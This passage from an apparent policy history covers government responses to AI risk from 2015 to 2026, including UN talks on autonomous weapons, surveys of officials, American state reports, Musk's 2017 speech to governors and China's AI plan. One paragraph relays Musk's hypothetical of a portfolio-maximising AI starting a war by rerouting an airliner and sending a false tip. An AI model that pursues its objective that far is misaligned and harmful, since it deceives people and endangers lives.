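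Much of this depended on the definition of an autonomous weapon. Norway described one as a weapon that finds and attacks targets with lethal force and no human intervention. A broad reading includes some ship defences that have been in use for decades, but on a narrow reading such weapons may never exist. Evans (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings*, reports that the delegates disagreed about whether any such weapons existed or could exist in the foreseeable future. A state could call a ban premature because it considered the weapons imaginary, or out of self-interest because it already had some.

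The delegates had expert advice. Stuart Russell warned them about the weapons in person. Sean Legassick said DeepMind supported a ban, and two of the invited experts thought inspectors could check compliance much as they do for chemical weapons.

Evans lists China among the supporters of a prohibition, while Wareham puts it among the states that opposed any action at that stage. Wareham's account fits better with China's later statement, in April 2018, that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them.

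Most of the 22 states that supported a ban gave up very little by doing so. Costa Rica and Panama have no armies, and the Holy See was not going to build autonomous weapons. These states may well have been sincere, but they had nothing to lose. Pakistan had large armed forces and a rival in neighbouring India, so its support is better evidence of concern, although it may also have feared that India would get the weapons first. The major military powers had the most to give up, and most of them opposed a ban.

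The group's conclusions also required little of states. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* reports that the group concluded that existing humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them. The group was to meet for ten more days in 2018. The campaign had wanted at least four weeks, but few states supported more time, mainly because of the expense.

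Support for new rules has grown a great deal since then. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that 97 countries had publicly stated their views by 2020 and that 30 wanted a ban. In November 2026 campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The figures for 2017 and 2026 measure different things, because a binding agreement could restrict the weapons without banning them all.

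The talks have moved much more slowly. At a conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a treaty. They agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument" and to decide afterwards whether it would be binding.

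António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026. Activists say armed drones able to choose and strike targets by themselves have already been used in a few conflicts, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

Some observers now want to negotiate outside the convention, where no single state could block an agreement. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and most countries joined the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way might put pressure on those three countries, but at first it would mostly bind states that were not building the weapons.

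## Whether officials lagged behind the experts

Very little of the money that governments had announced for AI by the end of 2018 can be traced to reducing risk. Officials may have ignored the experts, or they may have listened and concluded, as many experts did, that the worst dangers were a long way off. There was an attention gap if officials gave the risks less attention or commitment than expert concern warranted. To judge this, we can ask whether officials noticed the risks later than experts, worried about different risks, expected slower progress, or spent less than the concern warranted.

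### Four governments compared

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 is a convenient starting point for measuring how far officials lagged. Nearly half of the researchers surveyed in 2016 wanted safety research to have more priority, so the table uses the modest standard that a government should have set aside some money for technical work on safety. Meeting the Asilomar principle of planning in proportion to expected impact would take much more.

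| Government | Noticed later? | Worried about different risks? | Expected slower progress? | Spent too little? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | By about a year; earlier on weapons | Partly; more about jobs, bias and rivals, less about loss of control | Slightly | Probably; DARPA funded explainable systems, but the safety strategy had no budget |
| Britain | By about 16 months | Partly; more about bias, jobs and liability | Probably; the Lords saw "little to no progress" towards general AI | Yes; £9 million for an ethics centre, nothing traceable to safety research |
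| China | By 30 months at most | Unclear; "controllable" probably meant control by the state | Unclear; its plan gave no date for general AI | Unclear; it ordered monitoring but gave no sum |
| European Union | By about 16 months | Partly; liability came first | Not in the 2016 draft; the final text is too vague to tell | Unclear on research; its data law did impose real costs |

Officials did best on timing. The lags are measured to the date a document was published, but drafters must have started work earlier, so the true delays were shorter. The Pentagon was ahead of the experts on weapons, since its 2012 rule on human judgment came before all three expert statements.

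Experts and officials also worried about many of the same risks, including jobs, bias and accidents. They differed most on loss of control and on rivalry between states. Hassabis saw danger in the race to develop AI, while many officials feared that their own country would fall behind.

Officials' forecasts differed little from researchers', at least in the United States, where officials were only somewhat more confident that general AI was over 20 years away. Governments lagged most clearly in spending, although figures for China and the EU are missing, so there may have been some spending there.

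### What officials said when somebody asked them

Speeches and reports are only indirect evidence of what officials believed. A confidential survey of ministers or legislators from 2017 would be better, but researchers rarely surveyed them about AI. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (2021) that little was known about policymakers' preferences on AI. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers when they wrote *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025).

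Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 690 local officials in October 2020, mostly about self-driving cars, surgery by machines, surveillance and bias. Officials who used AI more at home or work approved of it more, both for military surveillance and for cars. Those who worried about privacy and biased algorithms approved of it less.

Hatz and colleagues surveyed about 500 local officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and just over half felt inadequately informed about the technology. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. If opinion could move 18 points in a year, the answers from 2022 are weak evidence of what officials thought in 2017.

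British MPs were no more confident. YouGov surveyed 108 of them in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Forty-four per cent were optimistic about AI, but only 23 per cent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Verdict, a business news site, reported that 69 per cent lacked confidence in the country's regulators on AI. Parliament discussed AI far less in 2017, so it is hard to believe that many more MPs felt they understood it then.

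Some American officials have since become very worried. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey from September 2026 in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the Defense Department. But in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), almost all the foreign policy experts thought governments were failing to keep pace, though they disagreed about most other things.

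### The American states in 2026

The most detailed comparison of officials with researchers is *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which covers all 18 reports that American state committees on AI had published. For each sector, such as health or education, it gave a report 0 points if the report did not mention AI's benefits, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantial discussion. It scored risks the same way, so a sector could receive at most 36 points for benefits and 36 for risks.

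Benefits scored higher than risks across the sectors. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No committee mentioned any risk in agriculture.

Migineishvili and colleagues also checked which risks the committees named against a database built from 65 research documents.

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
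| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes | 48% | 0% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, because the database consists of documents written to catalogue risks, while most of the committees also had to consider growth or better public services. A state government can do little about loss of control anyway. Still, nearly all of the committees' reports date from 2023 or later, when the subject was widely covered in the news, and none of the 18 mentioned it. The officials of 2017 were evidently not unusual in leaving it out.

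The committees may have been influenced by whom they heard from. New Jersey's committee had 35 outside contributors, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups. Vermont's, the only one of the 18 that dates back to 2018, recommended against new state regulation specific to AI when it reported in 2020.

### What the public thought in 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Their survey is the best evidence of what voters wanted at the time.

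Eighty-two per cent of Americans agreed that AI and robots need careful management, compared with an EU average of 88 per cent in a 2017 poll. But that statement is easy to agree with, and fewer than half of EU residents had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year. When asked about particular problems, Americans ranked surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy highest. Those concerns are closer to the ones in official documents than to Bostrom's.

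In the Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, respondents also judged how likely 15 global dangers were within ten years and how much harm they would do. They rated AI among the less likely and less harmful. Nearly 1,000 experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's 2018 risk report took a similar view of harm from new technology, a category that included AI. Officials who consulted specialists in global risk instead of machine-learning researchers would therefore have found little reason to give AI a higher priority.

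The answers about more advanced AI seem to point the other way. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, 12 per cent of American respondents expected such machines to be extremely bad for humanity, possibly causing extinction. AI researchers had given that outcome an average probability of 9 per cent. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. On balance, though, Americans expected harm from the machines, while researchers expected good. The same Americans may have ranked AI low among global dangers because they thought the harm would come after the ten-year period.

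Voters were also more worried than experts in the later survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, but both groups considered existential risks much less likely and much more damaging than economic or ethical ones. An official who followed either group could therefore rank existential risks below the others by likelihood or above them by damage.

### Was there a gap at all?

A defender of the governments of 2017 could argue that they did roughly what the typical expert would have done, and that only a minority of experts had cause to complain. Most researchers surveyed in 2016 thought loss of control was less valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and even MIRI advised against broad regulation. Officials took up AI within a year or two of the first open letter, asked experts to testify and mostly repeated what they heard.

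A critic who thought officials lagged behind the experts would begin with the same survey. The typical researcher did not rule out an outcome as bad as extinction, and four times as many respondents wanted safety research to have more priority as wanted it to have less. Safety research was cheap to fund, as Musk's donation had shown, yet Britain earmarked nothing for it. Experts had made their clearest demand about weapons, but the strongest military powers opposed a ban.

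The defence is right about regulation and timing, but it doesn't hold for research money, because the typical expert wanted more spent on safety. The critic's point about weapons is sound, but it concerns what governments wanted more than what they noticed. Officials therefore did lag behind the experts, mainly in funding research on controlling AI, and the gap was wide given how little money would have closed it. It is much wider if governments are compared with Musk or Bostrom instead of the typical expert.

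### Five explanations for the shortfall

*AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) lists three conditions a bad situation must meet to become a policy problem: people must find it intolerable, government must be able to do something about it, and it must seem a legitimate matter for government. In 2017 the risk of losing control of AI did not meet the first condition and arguably did not meet the second, since nobody had proposed much for governments to do except fund research. This helps explain why governments did so little, but not why they funded so little of that research.

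Disagreement among experts is the most charitable explanation for officials' inaction, but it seems to explain only part of it. It fits superintelligence, where the White House and the Lords both cited sceptical experts when they held back. But if it were the full explanation, officials would have acted where experts agreed, and a large group of AI company founders got little when they asked for action on weapons.

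Some of the disagreement among experts may also have come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a later survey in which many skilled machine-learning experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and those least familiar with the ideas were also the least concerned. Learning about the ideas may make people more concerned, or people who are already worried may read more about them. If experts were similarly unfamiliar with the ideas in 2017, some of the sceptics whom officials consulted had never examined the argument they rejected.

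Governments may also have neglected the risks of AI because they seemed far off. Distance alone is not a convincing explanation, because governments had adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change in December 2015, although much of the damage it aims to prevent is decades away. Climate scientists, however, largely agreed with one another and had measurements to show. Distance probably mattered for AI because the risks were also in doubt. Some official procedures also limited attention to distant risks, since the British risk register and the European Parliament's request for laws looked only a limited number of years ahead.

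Congress was short of technical staff. From 1972 it had an Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote some 750 reports before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. A team at the Government Accountability Office took over part of its work only in 2019, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, 81 per cent of senior congressional staff called access to good non-partisan expertise very important, but only 24 per cent were very satisfied with what they had.

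However, the lack of staff helps explain why so few lawmakers understood AI more than it explains how governments ranked its risks. If staffing were the main problem, well-staffed governments should have been more concerned. The White House had plenty of technical staff in 2016, and it still chose to put off dealing with superintelligence. Germany never closed its equivalent of the congressional office, yet Merkel said less about risk than May or Macron did. This is only weak evidence, because a parliament's researchers don't write a chancellor's speeches. Horowitz and Kahn's finding also suggests that familiarity with AI can make officials keener on it.

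Officials may have lagged behind the experts because voters did not ask for action. The 2018 survey supports this explanation, as does Clinton's story about her nervous staff. But public support was evidently not enough by itself when it did come. By 2023, 63 per cent of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). Yet in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff, only 11 per cent expected Congress to pass a federal framework for AI. However, people who tell a pollster they favour a ban may not base their vote on it.

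The last explanation is that other problems were more urgent. An earlier edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, from the same series of surveys, found that 82 per cent of staff expected Congress to renew the aviation regulator's authority that year, while 13 per cent expected a law on AI. Only the aviation renewal had a deadline. These figures measure what staff thought would pass, not what they thought mattered. Ministers' diaries or cabinet papers showing that AI was set aside for other business would be better evidence for 2017. Urgent business can explain why a British minister occupied with leaving the EU had no time for superintelligence, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of research money, because a research council could have awarded that without involving the minister.

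Doubt and distance together are probably the best explanation for the lag on loss of control. None of the five reasons explains much about policy on weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel had the experts and the staff, and were already negotiating on the subject. They most likely opposed a ban because they wanted to keep the option of building the weapons.

### Were they wrong, and were they unreasonable?

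Whether officials in 2017 were reasonable depends on what they could have known at the time, not on what AI had become by 2026. They could have been wrong about the pace of AI and still have been reasonable, just as a forecaster who gives rain a 10 per cent chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it rains.

Officials misjudged the pace of progress by expecting narrow systems to stay narrow for so long. It is less clear whether they were wrong about the date of general AI, because experts still disagree. In *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), experts say that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, with AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary on such forecasts, contrasts an investor's prediction of general AI in 2027, which did not define the term, with the median answer of 2050 from a forecasting panel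 surveyed in the spring of 2026. The panel's definition was demanding, requiring a machine to outdo the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a person.

Researchers made the same mistakes as officials, though for a while their forecasts held up quite well. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, checked the shorter-term predictions with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. The researchers scored 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50 per cent. Moving all their dates later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 would have made the score worse. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counted six milestones that they had placed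 too early and six too late, so they had no obvious bias.

In 2021 forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it scored 50.3 per cent. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Officials who relied on experts would have made the same errors.

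At least superficially, the American public forecast the speed of AI progress better than researchers did. Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers by the method Grace and colleagues had used, and got a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, compared with 2061 for researchers. The public had an easier definition, which only required machines to beat the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks. Even so, 2026 looks more plausible now than it did then. But the same respondents gave the 15 global dangers such high odds that, taken literally, they implied about eight would happen within a decade. They seem to have expected most dramatic events to happen soon, so an official would have been right to ignore their date.

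Officials also had historical reasons to doubt predictions of human-level AI. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts seem to have discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier optimism had proved so wrong. An official who started work in the 1980s would have learned to distrust such predictions, and would have been right to do so for most of their career.

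In 2017 it was reasonable to think that general AI was probably decades away, but less reasonable to disregard the chance that it would come sooner. The survey by Grace and colleagues, public from May 2017, put the chance of its arriving by 2025 at 10 per cent. The White House and the Commons committee had reported before then and cannot be blamed for missing the survey. The Lords, Villani and the ministers behind Britain's £950 million came later and should have taken it into account.

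A government could have responded sensibly to a one-in-ten chance without spending much, by funding a small programme of safety research, making somebody responsible for following progress, and deciding in advance what would change its mind. The White House came closest in 2016, when the Council recommended tracking milestones, but the office that would have done most of the tracking soon lost most of its staff.

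## Whether the warnings changed the policy agenda

By the end of 2018 Britain had an ethics centre, diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons, and officials in several countries were writing about bias. The people who had warned about AI might reasonably claim some credit, but the timing alone does not show that their warnings had any effect. Governments often take up a subject for their own reasons while well-known people happen to be talking about it.

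### How a subject gets onto the agenda

The best-known account of agenda-setting comes from John Kingdon, who studied health and transport policy in Washington in the 1970s. He described problems, policies and politics as three "streams" of activity that run more or less independently.

In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. This can happen because of a focusing event, such as a disaster, or an indicator, such as a rising unemployment rate. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals and drop those that are unworkable, too expensive or offensive to the values of whoever must approve them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office. A subject gets onto the agenda when somebody, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, joins the three streams during a short period when officials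 are receptive, which he called a policy window.

For example, US government auditors had criticised airport passenger screening for years without much result. The hijackings of 11 September 2001 suddenly changed the public mood and made weak screening an urgent problem, and within ten weeks Congress had made screening a federal job.

In 2017 people who feared losing control of AI were badly placed to change the policy agenda. Experts disagreed about how serious the problem was, hardly anyone had a proposal beyond research, and the new American president had promised to cut regulation. Supporters of self-driving cars were much better placed because they had industry backing and a draft bill, which the House passed that September.

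Kingdon's account is better for organising a history than for predicting events, because a historian can nearly always blame a failure on a missing stream afterwards. But it does highlight that an official who believes a warning still needs a way to act on it, a point that the people giving the warnings tended to overlook.

### Testing a claimed effect

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A speech in July cannot have prompted a bill introduced that February, although it might have helped the bill pass. If a policy followed a warning, that is only weak evidence that the warning caused it, because so much happened in AI policy in 2017 and 2018 that almost any event came shortly before another.

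A documented link, such as a minister's statement that a particular letter prompted a decision, a memo, or a sponsor's explanation of where a bill came from, is better evidence. Even this can mislead, because politicians like to attach famous names to things they already wanted to do. A warning given in a private meeting may also leave no record even if it influenced policy.

The hardest part of judging whether the warnings changed policy is working out what governments would have done without them. This can't be observed, but it helps to know whether a government was already moving toward the policy, whether other governments adopted it without hearing the warnings, and whether some other motive would have been enough to produce it.

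### What 63 federal documents cited

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, looked for such links across a large part of American AI policy. He studied 63 documents, dated from January 2016 to December 2020, that the federal government had listed on its website as key strategic documents on AI. They included technical reports, strategies, budgets and statements of ethical principles. Working alone, he went through about 2,300 pages and labelled each relevant paragraph by the problems, solutions and events it mentioned, and by its issue frame, the angle from which it presented AI. He gave every document equal weight when comparing totals, so that very long ones would not dominate.

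Schiff classed almost 96 per cent of the focusing events in these documents as "traditional", which mostly meant economic, technical or geopolitical. Forty documents mentioned at least one such event, while only ten mentioned a scandal, a disaster or a protest. The documents seldom mentioned wrongful arrests or crashes of self-driving cars, which newspapers had covered heavily. Schiff found that the warnings of Hawking and Musk were "hardly present".

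That last finding matters more here than the 96 per cent, which shows that officials seldom cited actual harms but doesn't by itself show that they ignored the experts. Schiff put "expert concerns" in the traditional category, along with victories at games such as Go, so an official who cited Hawking's warning would have raised the figure.

He counted issue frames in two ways, and the results look very different.

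| Issue frame | Documents that used it | Documents in which it was the leading frame |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

In the other seven documents, no frame came out ahead. Officials tended to mention ethics in introductions and mission statements and to say less about it when they got to solutions, so the middle column, where ethics almost matches innovation, overstates how much they cared about it. They often valued ethics as a means to something else. The Commerce Department, for instance, worried that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology".

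General AI rarely came up in the policy documents Schiff studied. It accounted for fewer than 63 of the nearly 4,700 mentions of policy problems he recorded, so he left it out of his analysis, which covered only problems mentioned at least once per document on average. Rivalry with other countries was the leading problem in only four documents, which is surprising given how much American commentators wrote about a race.

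One person did all the labelling, so nobody knows how far a second reader would have agreed. Most of the documents came from the executive branch, and Schiff did not study congressional hearings, lobbying or private meetings. He acknowledges that scandals and warnings might have influenced legislators or the public without appearing in agency reports. The government also chose which documents to list, and an agency that wanted to look forward-thinking would probably have left out embarrassing ones. Still, if the celebrity warnings had become a common reason for federal action, some sign of it should have appeared in the 2,300 pages.

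Schiff suggests that officials took up the ethical problems that seemed to have technical fixes, such as privacy, but not those that would have required larger social changes, such as inequality. This fits Kingdon's idea that unworkable or unacceptable proposals drop out early. Schiff's explanation may also apply to the risk of losing control of AI, which had no technical fix in 2017, but Schiff did not test that.

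### Musk's warning to the governors

Private meetings matter in Musk's case because he had one with the president. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that he used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama to encourage AI regulation instead of promoting his companies, and adds that the two had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015. That was 20 months before the White House report on AI. The timing would allow some influence, but the account is Musk's, and the report recommended nothing like what he wanted. His own verdict, which he gave to the podcaster Joe Rogan in September 2018, was gloomy. "This was futile," he said. "I tried for years. Nobody listened." (TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018) has the quotation.)

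Elon Musk gave his most public warning on 15 July 2017, at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk thought they would, but went on to call AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*.

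Musk argued for acting early because regulators usually step in only after a lot of bad things have happened, the public has complained, and companies have spent years resisting. He said this had been tolerable for cars, aircraft and drugs, which harmed some people but never threatened society as a whole. He also thought companies would not slow down by themselves, because of the same race that worried Hassabis. A company that stopped to check its AI would lose to one that did not, and its shareholders would object, so a regulator had to make all of them pause at once.

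Musk explained how the harm could happen, which most politicians of the period did not. In his example, an AI meant to maximise the value of a share portfolio might buy defence stocks and then start a war, perhaps by rerouting an airliner over a conflict zone and sending a false tip that an enemy aircraft was coming. The example is lurid, but it illustrates Stuart Russell's point that a system can take its objective too far. The scenario was probably less memorable than Musk's image of robots walking down the street killing people.

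Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone understood what they would regulate, as Higgins reported in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*. Musk replied that companies would complain but probably not leave the country. He could have given the better answer that his proposed agency would learn about AI before writing any rules. By early August he was emphasizing that study should come first (Korosec, 2017, in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*).

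John Hickenlooper of Colorado said of the governors' reaction to Elon Musk's warning that "you could have heard a pin drop", according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*. The effect doesn't seem to have lasted. When reporters approached governors who had been at the meeting for NBC News' *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different* (2025), only Terry McAuliffe of Virginia, out of nearly 20 attendees, recalled the speech in any detail. He thought Musk had scared a lot of people in the room, but others remembered the session as unremarkable. The eight years that had passed may explain some of the forgetting, though people tend to remember a speech that changed their minds. AI had taken up only a small part of the hour, as Morris (2017) noted in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization’*, and the rest was about cars,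 energy and space travel.

Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* collected five replies, none of which supported Musk's call to regulate advanced AI immediately. Oren Etzioni called Musk's fears a distraction from jobs and weapons, and wrote that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Toby Walsh found Musk alarmist, but wanted governments to start regulating at once, beginning with the "stupid AI" already in use. His examples were biased algorithms, killer robots and technology companies' hold on personal data. Martin Ford, who had written a book on automation and unemployment, thought the worry about existential risk was legitimate but at least 30 to 50 years off, and feared that restrictions would let China get ahead.

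Discover did not ask Russell or anyone from DeepMind, who might have been more sympathetic. Even so, Walsh's reply could have helped a governor, since states can do something about biased software but very little about superintelligence. Reporters gave more attention to the quarrel over Musk than to this advice.

### What the states did next

Vermont was the first state to create an AI task force. Its governor signed the bill on 21 May 2018, ten months after Musk's speech, but the speech could not have prompted the bill's introduction. The House had sent it to a committee on 22 February 2017, almost five months before the speech, according to LegiScan's *An act relating to the creation of the Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2018).

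Its sponsor, Brian Cina, told VTDigger (2018) that he was worried about surveillance, mass data collection and violence. He had originally hoped that a commission might also attract AI developers to Vermont, but decided that the state should learn more first. The article does not mention Musk. Legislators seem to have been impressed instead by a local project. A foundation in the town of Lincoln had built a talking robot called Bina48, meant to simulate a particular person's mind, and the foundation's director testified to the committee. Robin Chesnut-Tangerman, a committee member, said he was stunned to find such work going on "right here in Vermont".

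Musk's speech may have made the bill easier to pass, but nobody involved has said so on record. The task force did not adopt his remedy. Its 14 members concluded that regulating the technology itself would have unintended consequences, and they preferred a code of ethics (StateScoop's *Vermont calls for AI ‘code of ethics’*).

In California, the warnings were linked to legislative action. Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the State Assembly, introduced a resolution on 5 April 2018 supporting the 23 Asilomar principles. He told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles and that Musk and Hawking had endorsed them. The resolution passed the Assembly in June and the Senate on 30 August, and Plural Policy's *Relative to the 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists 73 sponsors. The Senate vote was unanimous, according to Future of Life Institute's *State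 of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) endorsed the principles as "guiding values" for AI and related policy. This is the best-documented success for the experts' warnings in any American legislature of the period, because without the Asilomar meeting there would have been no principles to endorse. It is also about the smallest thing a legislature can do. The measure provided no money and did not require anyone to follow the principles, which is probably why the vote was unanimous. The principle on catastrophic risks would have been quite demanding if the state had applied it.

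More than six years after the 2018 resolution, a California State Assembly committee considered a "virtually identical" one expressing continued support. In September 2025, California passed a binding law on catastrophic risk that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The 2018 resolution may have prepared some members for this law, but the law came after the release of ChatGPT and a long fight over an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed.

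State AI policy also depends on conditions unrelated to warnings. *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation* reports that states made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising, and that Democrats and liberals were more likely to support consumer protections. Crediting a speech with a state law therefore requires checking whether the state's economy and the party in power would explain the law equally well.

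### Putin's sentence in American arguments

Americans began quoting Putin's remark about the "ruler of the world" within days of his talk to schoolchildren on 1 September 2017. *Putin and Musk are right* (2017), which summarises a CNN opinion article for the website of the Washington defence think tank CNAS, describes Putin's view as increasingly common among national security leaders. Musk responded on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.

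In *A Sputnik Moment for Artificial Intelligence Geopolitics*, Evanoff and Roberts (2017) cited Putin's warning against a monopoly and concluded that countries needed common rules. They thought Trump's administration had paid AI little attention, so they wanted Congress to set a national agenda and press for international regulation. They hoped a new Sputnik moment would lead to cooperation rather than a race like the one that followed the original.

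*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (May 2018) credited Putin with bringing AI out of laboratories and "the basement of the Pentagon" to the forefront of international politics. The dates make this doubtful, because some officials had been thinking in terms of a race for months before Putin spoke. Ted Cruz had warned in November 2016 about ceding leadership to China and Russia. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017, and China published its plan in July. The CNN article's writer had also already made the case in a report for Harvard.

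Congress created its national security commission on AI a year after Putin's remark to the children, but it would very likely have done so without the remark. China's plan gave Congress a much stronger reason, because China had the companies, the researchers and a published target for world leadership, while Russia had little of this.

Putin's sentence probably influenced policy less than it helped people who wanted more money for military AI. It was short and came from a head of state whom Americans already distrusted, so it made a good opening for their articles and speeches. Quotations like this can help keep a subject on the agenda, but people tend to quote them without their context. Immediately beforehand, Putin had warned of unpredictable threats, which was less useful to people arguing for a race.

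### Did AlphaGo prompt China's plan?

There is a better case that AlphaGo influenced policy. The two professors who said the Go matches had spurred Chinese politicians to invest were in a position to know, because they had advised the government. No such link is documented for Musk and the governors.

The State Council published its plan less than two months after the match against Ke Jie in May 2017, too soon for the match to have been the cause. A document that long, with targets for three different years and tasks for many ministries, takes more than a few weeks to write and approve. The match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 came 16 months before the plan, early enough to have prompted it.

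Beijing was already interested in AI before either AlphaGo match. In July 2015 the State Council listed it among the priorities in its "Internet Plus" guidelines for modernising the economy. In May 2016, two months after Lee's defeat, several Chinese ministries issued a three-year programme for the AI industry, which they had presumably started work on before the match. China was also writing industrial plans for many other technologies, and the White House had published its own AI research strategy in October 2016. Without AlphaGo, the Chinese government would probably still have produced a plan for AI, though it might have come later, from a less senior body, or with a more modest goal than leading the world by 2030.

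AlphaGo's effect is easier to see in South Korea, where the government promised money two days after the last game. Given how short that gap was, no other explanation is very convincing, though officials may have already prepared some of the plans.

In both countries the matches worked as a focusing event that drew attention to falling behind rather than to AI risk. A government could instead have concluded that it needed to know how to control such systems, since a machine had just beaten one of the best players in the world with moves that experts did not understand. One reason this didn't happen is that scientists and companies who wanted research money already had proposals ready, while people who feared superintelligence had almost none. American officials also saw game-playing as a sign of progress. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in a 2019 document that Schiff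 quotes, listed it among AI's "dramatic advances".

### An experiment on state legislators

Unlike case histories, an experiment can establish whether officials would have responded to different messages, at least for a small response. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six messages at random.

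Some emails told a story, some provided information with a fact sheet, and some only described the think tank, as a comparison. Half of each kind presented AI as a matter of technological competition and half as a matter of ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes two of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar, and the researchers recorded who clicked on a link, registered or attended.

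Factual information raised engagement by 28 per cent relative to the plain description, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. If, hypothetically, 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, about 128 would have responded to the facts and 134 to the story. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective because the difference is small. Ethical and economic messages also did equally well, regardless of party.

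Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, and so did those in states that had not yet passed anything on AI. The people with the most to learn were therefore keen to hear about AI, except in legislatures with few resources, where many of them worked.

The experiment weakens the excuse that nobody in office in 2017 would have listened to talk of ethics. Four years later, legislators were as likely to click on a link in a message about a wrongful arrest as in one about competition with China. But clicking takes little effort, and a staff member may have done it. Schiff and Schiff did not test whether anyone later voted differently. They also sent no message about losing control of AI, so it remains unclear whether Musk's subject would have drawn as much interest as Williams's arrest, which a legislator can picture and write a law about.

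### After ChatGPT

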